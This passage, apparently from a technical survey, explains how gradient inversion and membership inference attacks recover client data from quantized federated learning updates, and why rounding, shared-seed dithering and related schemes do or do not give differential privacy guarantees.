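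Quantization affects gradient matching differently. In the one-weight model used earlier, the gradient is (2x − 1)x, and a client with x = 0.8 uploads 0.48. With a step size of 0.25 this rounds to 0.50, and a server that matches 0.50 finds x = 0.81. If the client sends only the sign, the server learns that the gradient is positive, so x is above 0.5 (assuming brightness is never negative). If other clients' updates later move the weight from 2 to 1.2, the same x gives a gradient of (1.2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.032, and the negative sign means x is below 0.83. Together, the two bits place x between 0.5 and 0.83. In a large network, every sign in the upload rules out some of the possible images, though many rule out the same ones.

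### The earlier belief in 8-bit protection

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the DLG attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and tested some defences against it, judging each by whether the reconstructed images were recognizable. Two 16-bit number formats failed to stop the attack. Using 8-bit integers stopped it but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, from 76.3% to 53.7%.

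Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland cited this result in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (2022) as showing that 8-bit quantization was sufficient, but they considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable in practice. *Mixed Precision Quantization to Tackle Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) described a version that loses less accuracy, with 8 bits for some layers and 16 for others. In a test with 15 clients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.9%, compared with 60.0% without quantization and 38.4% with differential privacy at ε = 1. The attack retrieved training images from ordinary gradients within 30 to 40 iterations but nothing from the quantized ones.

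These figures don't establish that quantization protects privacy with almost no drawback, because an attack may fail only because the server used the wrong measure of mismatch between gradients. An attack such as DLG compares the exact gradient of its guess with the rounded gradient in the upload. Even the true image then leaves a mismatch, and some wrong image may fit the rounding errors better. When the upload contains only signs, the comparison makes little sense, since the attack tries to match gradients of perhaps 0.001 to values of 1 and −1. Huang and colleagues gave a similar warning about pruning, a compression method that sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. They noted that the recommended amount of pruning came from tests against weaker attacks and might not be enough against newer ones.

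### An attack built for compressed updates

In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for an honest-but-curious server that receives compressed updates. Their clients trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet photos reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, in batches of 16 for five local epochs (passes over the data). The researchers assumed the server had already worked out the labels, and they removed BatchNorm layers from the larger networks they also tested.

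In this setting, Inverting Gradients failed even on uncompressed updates, so its failure on compressed ones would not have shown that compression protects the clients' data.

The new attack first reduces the number of unknowns. A 128 by 128 colour image has 49,152 values, and an ordinary gradient-matching attack adjusts all of them. Yue and colleagues search over images with a quarter of the width and height, which have 3,072 values. At each step the server enlarges the small image to full size and matches updates as usual, using the squared distance. The enlarged image cannot contain pixel-by-pixel static, so the search has less freedom to fit rounding errors.

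This search produces a blurry image, which the server then cleans up with a second network. The researchers trained that network to restore public ImageNet photos they had degraded by shrinking, blurring and adding noise.

Neither part was enough alone. Without the clean-up, the images showed some structure but were distorted. With the clean-up but a full-size search, the images were unrecognizable even after 20,000 iterations. Together, the two parts cut the number of iterations from about 10,000 to 100 and lowered LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2 on uncompressed updates.

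Yue and colleagues then compressed the updates in three ways: nearest rounding to 3 bits, QSGD at 3 bits, and sparsification that kept only the largest 5% of entries. In all three cases, the reconstructions looked similar to the original photos.

For one-bit signs, the attack needed another change. The server would like to compare the signs of its guess's gradient with the signs in the upload, but a tiny change in the guess usually leaves every sign as it was, so the search has no direction to follow. Yue and colleagues replaced the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. The server minimizes

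‖tanh(g′) − sign(g)‖²

where g′ is the gradient of the guess and g is the client's. Suppose the client's sign for one weight is +1. If the guess has a gradient of −0.2 there, this weight adds 1.43 to the mismatch, and if the guess has a gradient of 0.2, it adds 0.64. The server can now tell that it should raise the gradient, and by how much each pixel helps.

Signs carry no magnitudes, so the images recovered from them had low contrast. After the researchers stretched the contrast, the main objects and the structure of the background were visible. The average SSIM was only 0.37, partly because the colours had shifted, so here too the score understates the leak.

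A variant of this attack that replaced the clean-up network with an image generator failed on scenes with several main objects and did not reveal who was in photos of faces. The original attack's clean-up network was trained on the same collection that the targets came from, and such a network can invent plausible detail, so a sharp reconstruction does not prove that every detail came from the upload. The results also provide little evidence about models that resist gradient matching even without compression. Yue and colleagues succeeded against ResNet-18 without BatchNorm layers, while Valadi and colleagues failed against the standard version in training mode.

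### Training a network to invert updates

*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that avoids the search. The server collects images similar to the client's, computes each one's gradient on the current model, and compresses it exactly as the client would. It then trains a second network, the inverter, to predict the image from the compressed gradient, and applies it to the client's real upload. If clients switch to another quantizer, the server only has to compress its training gradients the new way and retrain, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics card in the image tests.

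Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with one image per update. For comparison, they ran two search-based attacks adapted to signs, Inverting Gradients and GI-GIP. GI-GIP searches the outputs of an image generator. The table gives the average SSIM.

| Attack | LeNet, full gradient | LeNet, signs | ResNet20, full gradient | ResNet20, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients | 0.711 | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
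| GI-GIP | 0.970 | 0.301 | 0.167 | 0.049 |
| Learning to Invert | 0.845 | 0.599 | 0.417 | 0.556 |

One-bit compression of LeNet's gradients appears to be a strong defence when judged by either of the first two attacks, but it degrades the inverter's reconstructions much less. The images that the inverter reconstructed from gradient signs had an average squared pixel error of 0.014, a typical error of about 12% of the brightness range. The main object was recognizable in all four of the example images that the paper compares. With 99% of the gradient entries pruned to zero, the inverter's reconstructions on LeNet still had an SSIM of 0.378.

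This LeNet has about 15,000 weights, so at one bit per weight the upload is about 15,000 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the image. The inverter fills in the missing detail from what it has learned about similar images, so a designer cannot rule out a recognizable reconstruction by showing that the upload is smaller than the data.

On ResNet20, the inverter did better with signs than with full gradients. The signs cannot contain more information, because a server with the full gradient could discard the magnitudes and run the same attack. The full-gradient result of 0.417 therefore understates what the full gradient reveals. Signs may be easier for the inverter to learn from, since they are all on the same scale.

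The same thing happened with text. Wu and colleagues used TAG, an older search-based attack, to recover 16-token passages from the gradients of a small language model. TAG recovered 74% of the tokens from full gradients and 100% from signs. Wu and colleagues attributed this to chance, because the mismatch measure they had written for signs happened to suit the problem better than the usual one. On a sentence classifier based on the language model BERT, TAG recovered only 1.6% of the tokens from signs, while the inverter recovered 64% from signs and 62% from full gradients.

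The inverter needs only a modest amount of suitable training data. Training on 5,000 images worked nearly as well as training on 50,000, and even with 500 the pixel error was lower than that of the two search-based attacks on compressed gradients. When the server had only images from other classes, the plain method did badly. Generating extra training images with similar frequency patterns lowered the squared error on signs to 0.036, compared with 0.091 for GI-GIP with images of the right classes. For the small language model, the server needed to know only how often each word occurs. An inverter trained on random words drawn at those frequencies recovered 88% of the tokens from signs.

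These tests were small, with at most four images or one passage per update. In the four-image tests, each image's gradient was reduced to signs separately, and the server saw the sum of the four sign vectors. A client that averages its batch first and then sends the signs reveals less, so a test of ordinary one-bit uploads would probably give a lower SSIM than the 0.432 reported for four images on LeNet.

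### A server that alters the model

*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstructions from quantized updates at a batch size of 32, but with a stronger adversary. The server keeps the agreed architecture but replaces the weights and biases before sending the model out. It gives all the neurons in one fully connected layer the same weights and different biases, so that each neuron switches on at a different threshold. The server then subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons to isolate a single image's contribution, divides as before to get the layer's input, and works back from that input to the image.

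PSNR measures reconstruction quality in decibels on a logarithmic scale and rises as pixel errors shrink. On ImageNet images without any defence, ARES reached a PSNR of 104.9 dB on a convolutional network, while the strongest earlier attack of this type reached 16.6 dB. When clients quantized their gradients, reconstructions improved as the number of bits rose. The number of bits matters partly because each subtraction combines the rounding errors of two neurons. Even with quantization, ARES scored about 5 times as high as the earlier attack on the convolutional network and 1.35 times as high on a fully connected one.

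A curious server has to use the weights that training produces, so these results do not show what it could recover. They matter to a designer who also wants protection from a malicious server, because tests on honestly trained weights will understate what that server could recover.

### Membership after rounding

A server needs much less information to test whether a client used a particular record than to reconstruct it. Suppose the client uploads 170,000 signs and the server compares them with the signs of the gradient for one record. If the client did not use the record, half the signs, or 85,000, should agree by chance. If using the record raises the agreement to 51%, the expected number is 86,700. If the signs are independent, the standard deviation is about 206, so the two cases are more than eight standard deviations apart. Real gradient entries depend on each other, which makes the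 test weaker, but the server can still combine many signs, each with a very small bias, to tell clearly whether the client used the record.

Experiments on quantized models suggest the same, although they tested finished models and not the uploads. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that membership inference worked nearly as well on most models with 4 to 8 bits per weight as on full-precision ones. Two-bit models leaked noticeably less but were much less accurate.

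### Why nearest rounding gives no differential privacy

No experiment can rule out a better attack, so a designer may want a proof that limits all of them. Nearest rounding cannot provide one. With a step size of 0.25, the boundary between the levels 0.25 and 0.50 is at 0.375. Suppose one dataset gives an update of 0.374 and another gives 0.376. The client always sends 0.25 for the first and always sends 0.50 for the second. Taking O in the definition of local differential privacy to be the single upload 0.25, the inequality becomes

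1 ≤ exp(ε) · 0 + δ.

No value of ε, however large, can satisfy this condition unless δ = 1, in which case the guarantee provides no privacy. The same argument applies to any deterministic quantizer that rounds two permitted inputs to different levels. This includes one-bit sign quantization, where the inputs 0.0001 and −0.0001 always give different uploads. Larger steps leave fewer boundaries between levels but do not remove the problem. The only exception is a quantizer that sends the same message for every permitted input, which is useless for training.

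### Why ordinary stochastic rounding also fails

Stochastic rounding randomly moves each input to one of its two neighbouring levels, so a server that sees any other level can rule that input out. The table compares four inputs at a step size of 0.25. One of them, 0.37, becomes 0.25 with probability 0.52 and 0.50 with probability 0.48.

| Other input | Possible uploads | What the definition requires |
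|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.25 (92%), 0.50 (8%) | ε of at least ln 6, about 1.8, if δ = 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 (60%), 0.75 (40%) | δ of at least 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 (40%), 1.00 (60%) | δ of 1 |

In the second row, 0.37 can produce the upload 0.25, but 0.60 cannot. In the third row, the two inputs share no possible uploads, so the server can always tell from a single upload which of them the client had. This happens whenever two inputs are at least two steps apart, and it can happen when they are only slightly more than one step apart, as with 0.24 and 0.51.

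Clipping usually leaves the inputs too far apart. If the client clips its update to length 1 and uses a step size of 0.25, one weight can still range from −1 to 1, which is eight steps. Spreading a small difference over many weights does not help either. If 1,000 weights each have an independent 1% chance of taking a level that is possible for one dataset but not the other, the server sees at least one such level with probability 99.996%.

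Using only two levels removes the gaps between cells but not the problem at the ends of the range. With levels at −1 and 1, rounding never changes inputs of exactly −1 or 1, so the server can tell them apart. Schemes that send extra values reveal more. QSGD, for example, uploads the update's norm without noise, so the server can distinguish two updates of different length regardless of the rounding.

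Nguyen, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision*, note that some earlier stochastic quantizers had no differential privacy guarantee, while others get one from random rounding but do not try to limit the rounding error. Their design chooses rounding probabilities that satisfy differential privacy for inputs in the same cell and keep the error as small as possible. Their proof does not cover inputs in different cells, which may still have no possible outputs in common. A quantizer designed for privacy has to give each possible upload a similar probability whichever permitted input it came from.

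Even without a guarantee, a server may be unable to reconstruct the data in practice. It may have no way to guess the two inputs in the proof, and a real update mixes many examples.

### What a designer can claim for a given bit rate

A designer can add up the bits a client sends over all rounds, including any scales or norms sent with the rounded numbers. This total is an upper limit on what the server can learn from the client, but the limit restricts little unless it is very small. At one bit for each of 170,000 weights, a client that joins 100 rounds sends 17 million bits, enough for almost 700 of the small images above. An upload of 1,000 one-bit values takes 125 bytes and cannot reproduce an arbitrary 3,072-byte image exactly, but it may still reveal a label or show that a particular record was present.

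The designer can also report that a named attack failed at a given bit rate, provided the same attack succeeded on the unrounded update and the tester adapted it to the quantizer. This result applies only to the model, batch size and number of local steps tested, so it does not justify calling 3-bit or one-bit uploads private in general. A designer who uses nearest or ordinary stochastic rounding without added noise cannot quote a meaningful ε at any useful bit rate.

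## Separating local noise from randomness the server can regenerate

A client that wants a meaningful ε has to randomize its upload with numbers that the server cannot reproduce. Computers generate random numbers from a seed, and anyone with the same seed and the same generator gets the same numbers. Suppose a client holds 0.37, draws noise of −1.20 and uploads −0.83. A server with the seed also generates −1.20, subtracts it and gets 0.37. It can recover every weight in the update exactly this way, however strong the noise was.

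### Who holds each seed

A designer can start by listing every random draw that goes into an upload and asking who could repeat it.

| Random draw | Who normally holds the seed | What a server with the seed learns |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in each batch | Client | Which examples the update depends on |
| Coin for stochastic rounding | Client | A narrower range for each number |
| Dither | Client and server | A narrower range for each number |
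| Random step size | Client and server | The exact width of the rounding error |
| Privacy noise | Client | The update without the noise |

Sampling a batch at random gives no privacy guarantee by itself, but it strengthens the guarantee that added noise provides. If each example enters a batch with probability p, and the noise alone gives ε′ for an example in the batch, the guarantee improves to ε = ln(1 + p(exp(ε′) − 1)). With p = 0.01 and ε′ = 1, ε is 0.017. A server that can repeat the sampling can tell which rounds used the example, and in those rounds ε is 1 again.

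A client can accidentally let the server regenerate its privacy noise. Training scripts often set one seed at the start so that others can repeat the results. If the server supplies that seed and the client draws its noise from the same generator, the server can compute the noise and subtract it. A seed taken from the clock is nearly as bad, because a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds and the server can try them all. The server can recognize the right seed by the length of the vector left after subtraction. For an update of a million weights, clipped to length 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 19.4 added to each weight, a wrong seed leaves a vector about 27,000 long, while the right seed leaves one no longer than 1.

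The client should use a cryptographically secure generator with its own seed for the local noise. This takes some work at scale. Kalinin and Pagh (2026) report in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* that privately training VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model, used petabytes of randomness. The server has to know the seed for the dither, but Lang and colleagues suggest that the client should still generate it, since a malicious server might choose a seed to its own advantage.

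### Subtractive dithered quantization

In subtractive dithered quantization, the client and the server generate the same random offset, called the dither, which is uniform over one quantization step. The client adds the dither before rounding, and the server subtracts it after decoding. With a step size of 1, a dither of 0.3 and an input of 0.62, the client rounds 0.92 to 1 and sends it. The server subtracts 0.3 and gets 0.7.

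The server also knows that the client rounded a number between 0.5 and 1.5, so the input lies between 0.2 and 1.2. The decoded value is the midpoint of this interval. Over all possible dithers, the decoded value is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of the input, as long as the input is inside the quantizer's range. Engineers like this property because the error no longer depends on the input.

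The server sees the message and the dither as well as the decoded value, but it could work out both from the decoded value alone. Since the dither lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the message is the whole number nearest to the decoded value. If the decoded value is 0.7, the message was 1 and the dither was 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The server therefore learns no more about the input than it would from seeing only the input plus uniform noise one step wide.

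An eavesdropper without the seed sees only the message, which is 1 for 62% of dithers and 0 for the rest. The scheme then amounts to ordinary stochastic rounding, which has no useful privacy guarantee either.

### Telling two inputs apart

Suppose one dataset gives 0.62 and another gives 0.42. The decoded value lies between 0.12 and 1.12 for the first and between −0.08 and 0.92 for the second. If the client holds 0.62, the decoded value exceeds 0.92 in 20% of cases, and the server can then rule out 0.42. In the other 80%, the decoded value is equally likely under either input.

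For two inputs a distance a apart, with a below the step size Δ, the server tells them apart with certainty in a fraction a/Δ of cases. If O is the set of decoded values that only one of the inputs can produce, the definition of local differential privacy requires

a/Δ ≤ exp(ε) · 0 + δ.

The scheme cannot satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε, and raising ε never lowers the δ it needs. Inputs at least one quantization step apart are always distinguishable.

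A very large step would make δ small, but it would add far too much error. For a weight between −1 and 1, the distance a can be 2, so δ = 10⁻⁵ requires a step of 200,000. The standard deviation of the error would then be about 57,700, compared with 19.4 for Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and the same δ. As with stochastic rounding, spreading a difference over many weights does not hide it. If the absolute differences between two updates add up to S, the chance that no weight reveals which update was sent is at most exp(−S/Δ). When S is three steps, the server can tell the updates apart at least 95% of the time.

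The same problem affects any scheme whose only randomness is shared, as Shahmiri, Ling and Li (2023) show in *Communication-Efficient Laplace Mechanism for Differential Privacy via Random Quantization*. Once the server knows the shared random numbers, the message is a fixed function of the data, as it is with nearest rounding. For any two inputs, δ must be at least the probability that they produce different messages under the same shared numbers.

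### Repeated uploads of the same value

The interval shrinks if the client uploads the same value again with a fresh dither. In the example, the server knows from one upload that the input is between 0.2 and 1.2. If the second dither is −0.4, the client rounds 0.22 to 0, and the server learns that the input is between −0.1 and 0.9. If the third is −0.1, the client rounds 0.52 to 1, which puts the input between 0.6 and 1.6. Together, the three uploads place it between 0.6 and 0.9.

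After T uploads, the remaining interval has width Δ minus the gap between the largest and smallest dithering errors. That gap averages Δ(T − 1)/(T + 1), so the expected width is 2Δ/(T + 1), or Δ/50 after 99 uploads. A server that takes the midpoint of the interval is then typically off by 0.007Δ, whereas averaging the 99 decoded values would leave an error of about 0.029Δ.

Updates normally change from round to round, but a client may resend one after a dropped connection. It should then send the original message again without drawing a new dither. A malicious server can also cause repeats by sending the same model several times to a client that trains on its full dataset without random batches.

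### Layered quantizers

Uniform noise of a fixed width gives no useful privacy guarantee, but a mixture of uniform noises of different widths can have exactly a Gaussian or Laplace distribution. A layered quantizer produces such a mixture by drawing a new random step size for each number.

Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2023), in *Communication Efficient Private Federated Learning Using Dithering*, draw a number V from a gamma distribution with shape 3/2 and rate 1/2, and set the quantization step to 2σ√V. The error is uniform between −σ√V and σ√V for a given V, and normal with standard deviation σ when averaged over V. To anyone who does not know V or the dither, the decoded value looks as if the client had added Gaussian noise. Sending it takes only about 5 to 12 bits per number.

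The server has to know V and the dither to decode, so it sees only uniform error of known width. About 3% of the weights have a step smaller than σ, and about 33 in a million have one smaller than σ/10. The server knows which weights these are and gets close approximations of their values. Shahmiri and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier layered quantizer for Laplace noise.

The a/Δ result shows how much the guarantee depends on keeping the seed secret from the server. Averaged over the random steps, the probability that the server can tell two inputs apart with certainty is 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a = 1 and σ = 5, someone without the seed faces ordinary Gaussian noise, with ε = 0.97 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For the server, δ is at least 0.08, 8,000 times as large.

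Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz assume that clients trust the server, and claim protection only against other clients and people who see the final model. They suggest that a government agency or a research institute run the server, or that it run in a protected area of hardware that its operator cannot read. In the hardware case, the seeds must also stay inside the protected area.

The paper's formula includes the noise of all N clients in the average, but a curious client knows its own noise and can subtract it. This multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √((N − 1)/N), a reduction of 29% with two clients and 0.5% with a hundred.

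Ling, Shiu and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning*, extend the idea from single numbers to short vectors, which compress better. Their scheme, CEPAM, produces exact Gaussian or Laplace noise. The client tries one shared dither after another until the error falls inside a randomly chosen region, then sends the rounded vector and the position of the accepted dither. A server with the seed can regenerate that region and use each rejected dither to rule out some further inputs.

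CEPAM also assumes a trusted server. So does the 2026 follow-up, *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*, which applies CEPAM to gradients. Ling and colleagues argue that adding noise and then quantizing is wasteful, because the rounding error contributes nothing to privacy between clients. Their scheme uses that error to protect privacy, but only against observers who lack the seed. Each client needs a separate seed, because clients that shared one could regenerate each other's steps and dithers.

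### Local noise under a shared dither

A designer who does not trust the server can still use a shared dither if the client adds local noise first. Kalinin and Pagh's mechanism is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise to each number and then rounding the result to a grid with a random public offset. An adversary who knows the offset still sees only the rounded noisy number, and post-processing such as rounding cannot weaken the privacy guarantee of the Gaussian noise.

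The total error is then Gaussian plus uniform. With a step equal to the standard deviation of the noise, the uniform part raises the variance by only a twelfth, so the designer loses little by ignoring it in the privacy calculation. Kalinin and Pagh draw the rounded value directly, which keeps the number of secret random bits from growing with the noise level. In their tests on ordinary private training, using cryptographically secure noise added about 3 to 7% to the running time. (Lang and colleagues also add local noise before the dither, but count the rounding error towards ε.)

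Shahmiri and colleagues use local noise to fix the layered quantizer for Laplace noise. The client and the server still share a random step and dither, but the client first adds local noise whose distribution depends on the step. When the step is small, the local noise makes up nearly all of the total, so the server no longer gets a close approximation of the input. The total error is exactly Laplace. For two inputs one unit apart, the privacy guarantee is ε against someone who sees only the decoded value and ℓε against the server, where ℓ is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. With ℓ = 2, the largest step is about 1.26/ε, and each smaller step is half the one before. Bringing ℓ closer to 1 requires smaller steps and more bits.

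### Poisson private representation

*Universal Exact Compression of Differentially Private Mechanisms*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), describes a different way to combine shared randomness with a local privacy guarantee. In its method, Poisson private representation, the client and the server share a list of possible outputs, and the client secretly chooses one at random. The method can compress any local mechanism, such as the Laplace mechanism.

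1. The client and the server use a shared seed to draw the same list of candidates Z₁, Z₂, … from Q.
2. The client gives the candidates increasing arrival times T₁, T₂, …, with random gaps that average 1.
3. It divides each arrival time by P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ), the ratio of the two densities at that candidate. Candidates that the mechanism favours get small adjusted times.
4. Using local randomness, it picks a position K, with the probability of each position proportional to its adjusted time to the power −α. The designer sets α above 1.
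5. It sends K, and the server looks up Z_K.

The value the server looks up has exactly the distribution P, as if the client had run the original mechanism and sent the result in full.

Suppose the list has only three candidates, α is 2, and one dataset gives them adjusted times of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their weights are 4, 1 and 0.25, so the client picks the candidates with probabilities of 76%, 19% and 5%. If the original mechanism has ε = ln 2, switching to another dataset can at most halve or double each adjusted time. Another dataset could therefore give times of 1, 0.5 and 1, and probabilities of 17%, 67% and 17%. The server knows all three candidates, but any of them could have come from either dataset.

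If a mechanism has ε-local differential privacy, changing the data changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most exp(αε). The probability of any K therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2αε), which gives 2αε-local differential privacy. This holds for every list of candidates, so the server may know the list. Similarly, an (ε, δ) guarantee becomes (2αε, 2δ). If α were infinite, the client would always pick the smallest adjusted time, and the guarantee would disappear.

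Post-processing cannot provide this guarantee, as Flamich, Güner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes*. In noise-then-quantize schemes, the client computes the message from a value that is already private. Here the client computes K from its data, and the noisy value appears only when the server looks it up, so the message needs its own privacy proof.

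With α = 2, the output of a mechanism that has ε = 1 for a whole update compresses to fewer than 10 bits on average, whatever the number of weights. But the guarantee against the server is ε = 4, so a client that wants ε = 1 against the server has to start from a mechanism with ε = 0.25.

Liu and colleagues also prove a tighter result that nearly removes the factor of two, but it requires α to be extremely close to 1. If ε is allowed to grow by 0.5 and the theorem's extra δ term is set to 10⁻⁵, α can exceed 1 by only about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the paper's upper bound on the message length grows to over a billion bits. At such values of δ, designers should plan with the factor 2α.

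### The running cost

The client has to examine candidates until it can be sure of its choice, and the number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the information the output carries about the data. Liu and colleagues split vectors into chunks to keep that number manageable. On a laptop, processing a vector of 1,000 numbers in chunks of 50 took 1.33 seconds at a strict privacy setting. At a looser setting, where each output reveals more, they needed chunks of two to four numbers, which took 0.01 to 0.6 seconds. At 1.33 seconds per thousand, an update of a million weights would take about 22 minutes.

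Flamich and colleagues state that the average number of candidates is at least the largest value of P(z)/Q(z). If Q is the mechanism's output distribution for some fixed input, an ε guarantee limits this ratio to at most exp(ε), which is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. The ratio has no upper limit when P and Q are Gaussians with the same variance and different means, so the average running time is infinite. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving Q a larger variance than P.

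Flamich and colleagues propose examining only a fixed number n of candidates, which a graphics card can process in parallel. The proof of the 2αε privacy bound holds for any n, so stopping early does not weaken privacy. However, the output no longer follows P exactly, and the bound on this error is loose. For a mechanism with ε = 1 and α = 2, guaranteeing a total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) of at most 0.1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but a designer would have to test this. The result also covers only pure ε guarantees, which excludes Gaussian noise, and the experiments used images rather than model updates.

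In *Communication-Efficient Publication of Sparse Vectors under Differential Privacy*, Hillebrand, Suppakitpaisarn and Shibuya (2025) compress randomized response, the coin-flipping method, applied to every entry of a vector that is mostly zeros. They reduce the running time by assigning entries to chunks at random. With 20 non-zero entries and ε = 1 per entry, the largest density ratio for the whole vector is exp(20), or about 485 million. If the client splits the vector into 20 random chunks, most chunks contain no more than one or two non-zero entries, and the largest ratios of all the chunks add up to about a hundred on average. The running time then grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries. The guarantee is per entry, so it weakens with every entry in which two vectors differ.

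### Mixing shared and local randomness in one bit

Clients can also share randomness with each other so that their errors cancel. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks*, Salehi, Aras and colleagues (2026) do this for vehicles that jointly learn to choose routes. Each vehicle uploads one bit per weight to a roadside unit, which acts as the server.

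The starting point is a one-bit quantizer with purely local randomness. The client clips each weight to a fixed range and sends 1 with a probability q that rises with the weight. At ε = 1, q runs from 27% to 73%, so every input can produce either bit. The server multiplies the bits by a larger scale factor to correct for q's narrower range.

In the correlated version, two vehicles share a random number V between 0 and 1. One sends 1 if V is below its q, and the other sends 1 if 1 − V is below its own q. A low V pushes the first towards 1 and the second towards 0, so part of the error cancels in the average. Each upload on its own still satisfies the ε guarantee. But if the server learns V, the bit is a fixed function of the weight and the guarantee no longer holds. The vehicles derive every V from one group secret, so if a single vehicle passes that secret to the server, the server can regenerate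 every V.

The scheme's extension, CPQ-λ, limits this damage by mixing in local randomness. Each vehicle uses V with probability λ and a number of its own otherwise. Against a server that knows V, the guarantee for one weight is

ln((exp(ε) + λ)/(1 − λ)),

which grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The server can also learn something without V, because it receives both uploads of each pair. For an original ε of 1, the formulas give the following values:

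| λ | Server knows the pairs but not V | Server knows V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.54 | 3.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.77 | 5.92 |
| 1 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The correlation also has some effect on attacks. In simulations of the version without local randomness at ε = 0.3 per weight, an attacker tried to infer where each vehicle had started from 100 rounds of uploads. The attacker was right 30% of the time, compared with 22% under independent quantization, 91% without any protection and 10% by guessing.

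Salehi and colleagues report that CPQ-λ has 16.5% lower squared error than independent quantization at the same privacy guarantee (ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for one whole upload of 29,653 weights). They calculated this for 50 vehicles with identical weights and λ = 0.627. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 4.4, far more than the 0.02 to which clients clip each weight's difference from the current model.

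The guarantee for the whole upload also requires V to stay secret. To meet the guarantee, the scheme sets ε for each weight to about 0.001. If the server learns V, the formula above gives 1.47 per weight, because the term in λ does not shrink with ε. Basic composition over all the weights then gives a total ε of about 44,000.

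## Setting the local noise

A client can avoid shared randomness altogether by adding noise that only it knows and then rounding the result. The order of the steps matters:

1. Decide what the guarantee protects, and set ε and δ for the whole training run.
2. Train locally and clip the update to a fixed length C.
3. Draw noise from a cryptographically secure generator with a secret seed.
4. Add the noise to the clipped update.
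5. Quantize the sum over a range fixed in advance.
6. Send the levels, and nothing else computed from the data.

The first decision sets the sensitivity, which is 2C if the guarantee covers replacing a client's whole dataset. *Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Learning Through Numerical Mechanism Design* (Guo, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2022) considers only removing a client or an example, so the sensitivity is C and half the noise gives the same ε. This ε compares a client's upload with one that contains only noise, so it is not directly comparable to an ε for replacement.

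The client must not choose C from its own data. The noise is proportional to C, and a server that receives a million noisy numbers can estimate their standard deviation to within about 0.07%, so it would learn C almost exactly.

The quantizer's range should be based on the noise, since the noise is usually far larger than the update. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a range from −4σ to 4σ leaves out about 63 numbers in a million. The client moves those to the nearest outermost level. It should not keep redrawing the noise until the noisy update fits, because the chance of a redraw depends on the data. With nearest rounding, eight levels over this range, or 3 bits per number, add about 11% to the variance, so finer levels would help little.

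### One number

Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the client adds Laplace noise of scale 2. The sensitivity is 2, so ε = 2/2 = 1. If the client then sends only the sign of the result, the probability of a plus is

1 − ½ exp(−1/2) = 0.697 for an input of 1, and ½ exp(−1/2) = 0.303 for an input of −1.

Every other input gives a probability between these two. The largest possible ratio is 0.697/0.303 = 2.30, so ε falls to ln 2.30, or about 0.83.

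This improvement can disappear with more levels. Suppose the quantizer also has a top level for noisy numbers above 2. An input of 1 reaches that level with probability 0.303, and an input of −1 with probability 0.112. The exact ratio of these probabilities is e, so ε is 1 again. Under Laplace noise, any boundary at or beyond the ends of the input range returns ε to 1. Rounding never raises ε above 1, but a designer can claim a lower value only after calculating it for the quantizer in use.

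### A whole update

For the earlier update of a million weights, clipped to length 1, the classical Gaussian formula gives σ = 19.4 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. This formula overestimates the privacy loss, since an exact calculation for the same noise gives ε = 0.35.

A client reveals less if it sends only the sign of each noisy weight. Suppose every weight is 0.001 in one update and −0.001 in another. After noise is added, the probability of a plus is 50.002% for each weight in the first update and 49.998% in the second, and the server sees a million such signs. For differences this small compared with the noise, the signs contain 2/π, or about 64%, of the statistical information in the unrounded numbers. Losing the rest has the same effect as raising σ from 19.4 to 24.3, which lowers ε to about 0.28. Rounding to eight levels between −4σ and 4σ keeps about 90% of the information, so ε falls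 by only about 5%.

### Adding up the budget

The same noise can give a very different ε if the client does not clip the update as a whole. Suppose it only limits each weight to between −1 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 19.4. Each weight taken alone still has ε = 0.5 by the classical formula. But two updates can now differ by 2 in each of their 1,000,000 weights, which puts them 2 × √1,000,000 = 2,000 apart, and ε for the whole update is about 5,750. If a paper reported 0.5 here, that figure would apply only to a server that looks at a single weight.

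To add up the cost over rounds, designers usually use Rényi differential privacy. If P and Q are the distributions of the upload under two datasets, their Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

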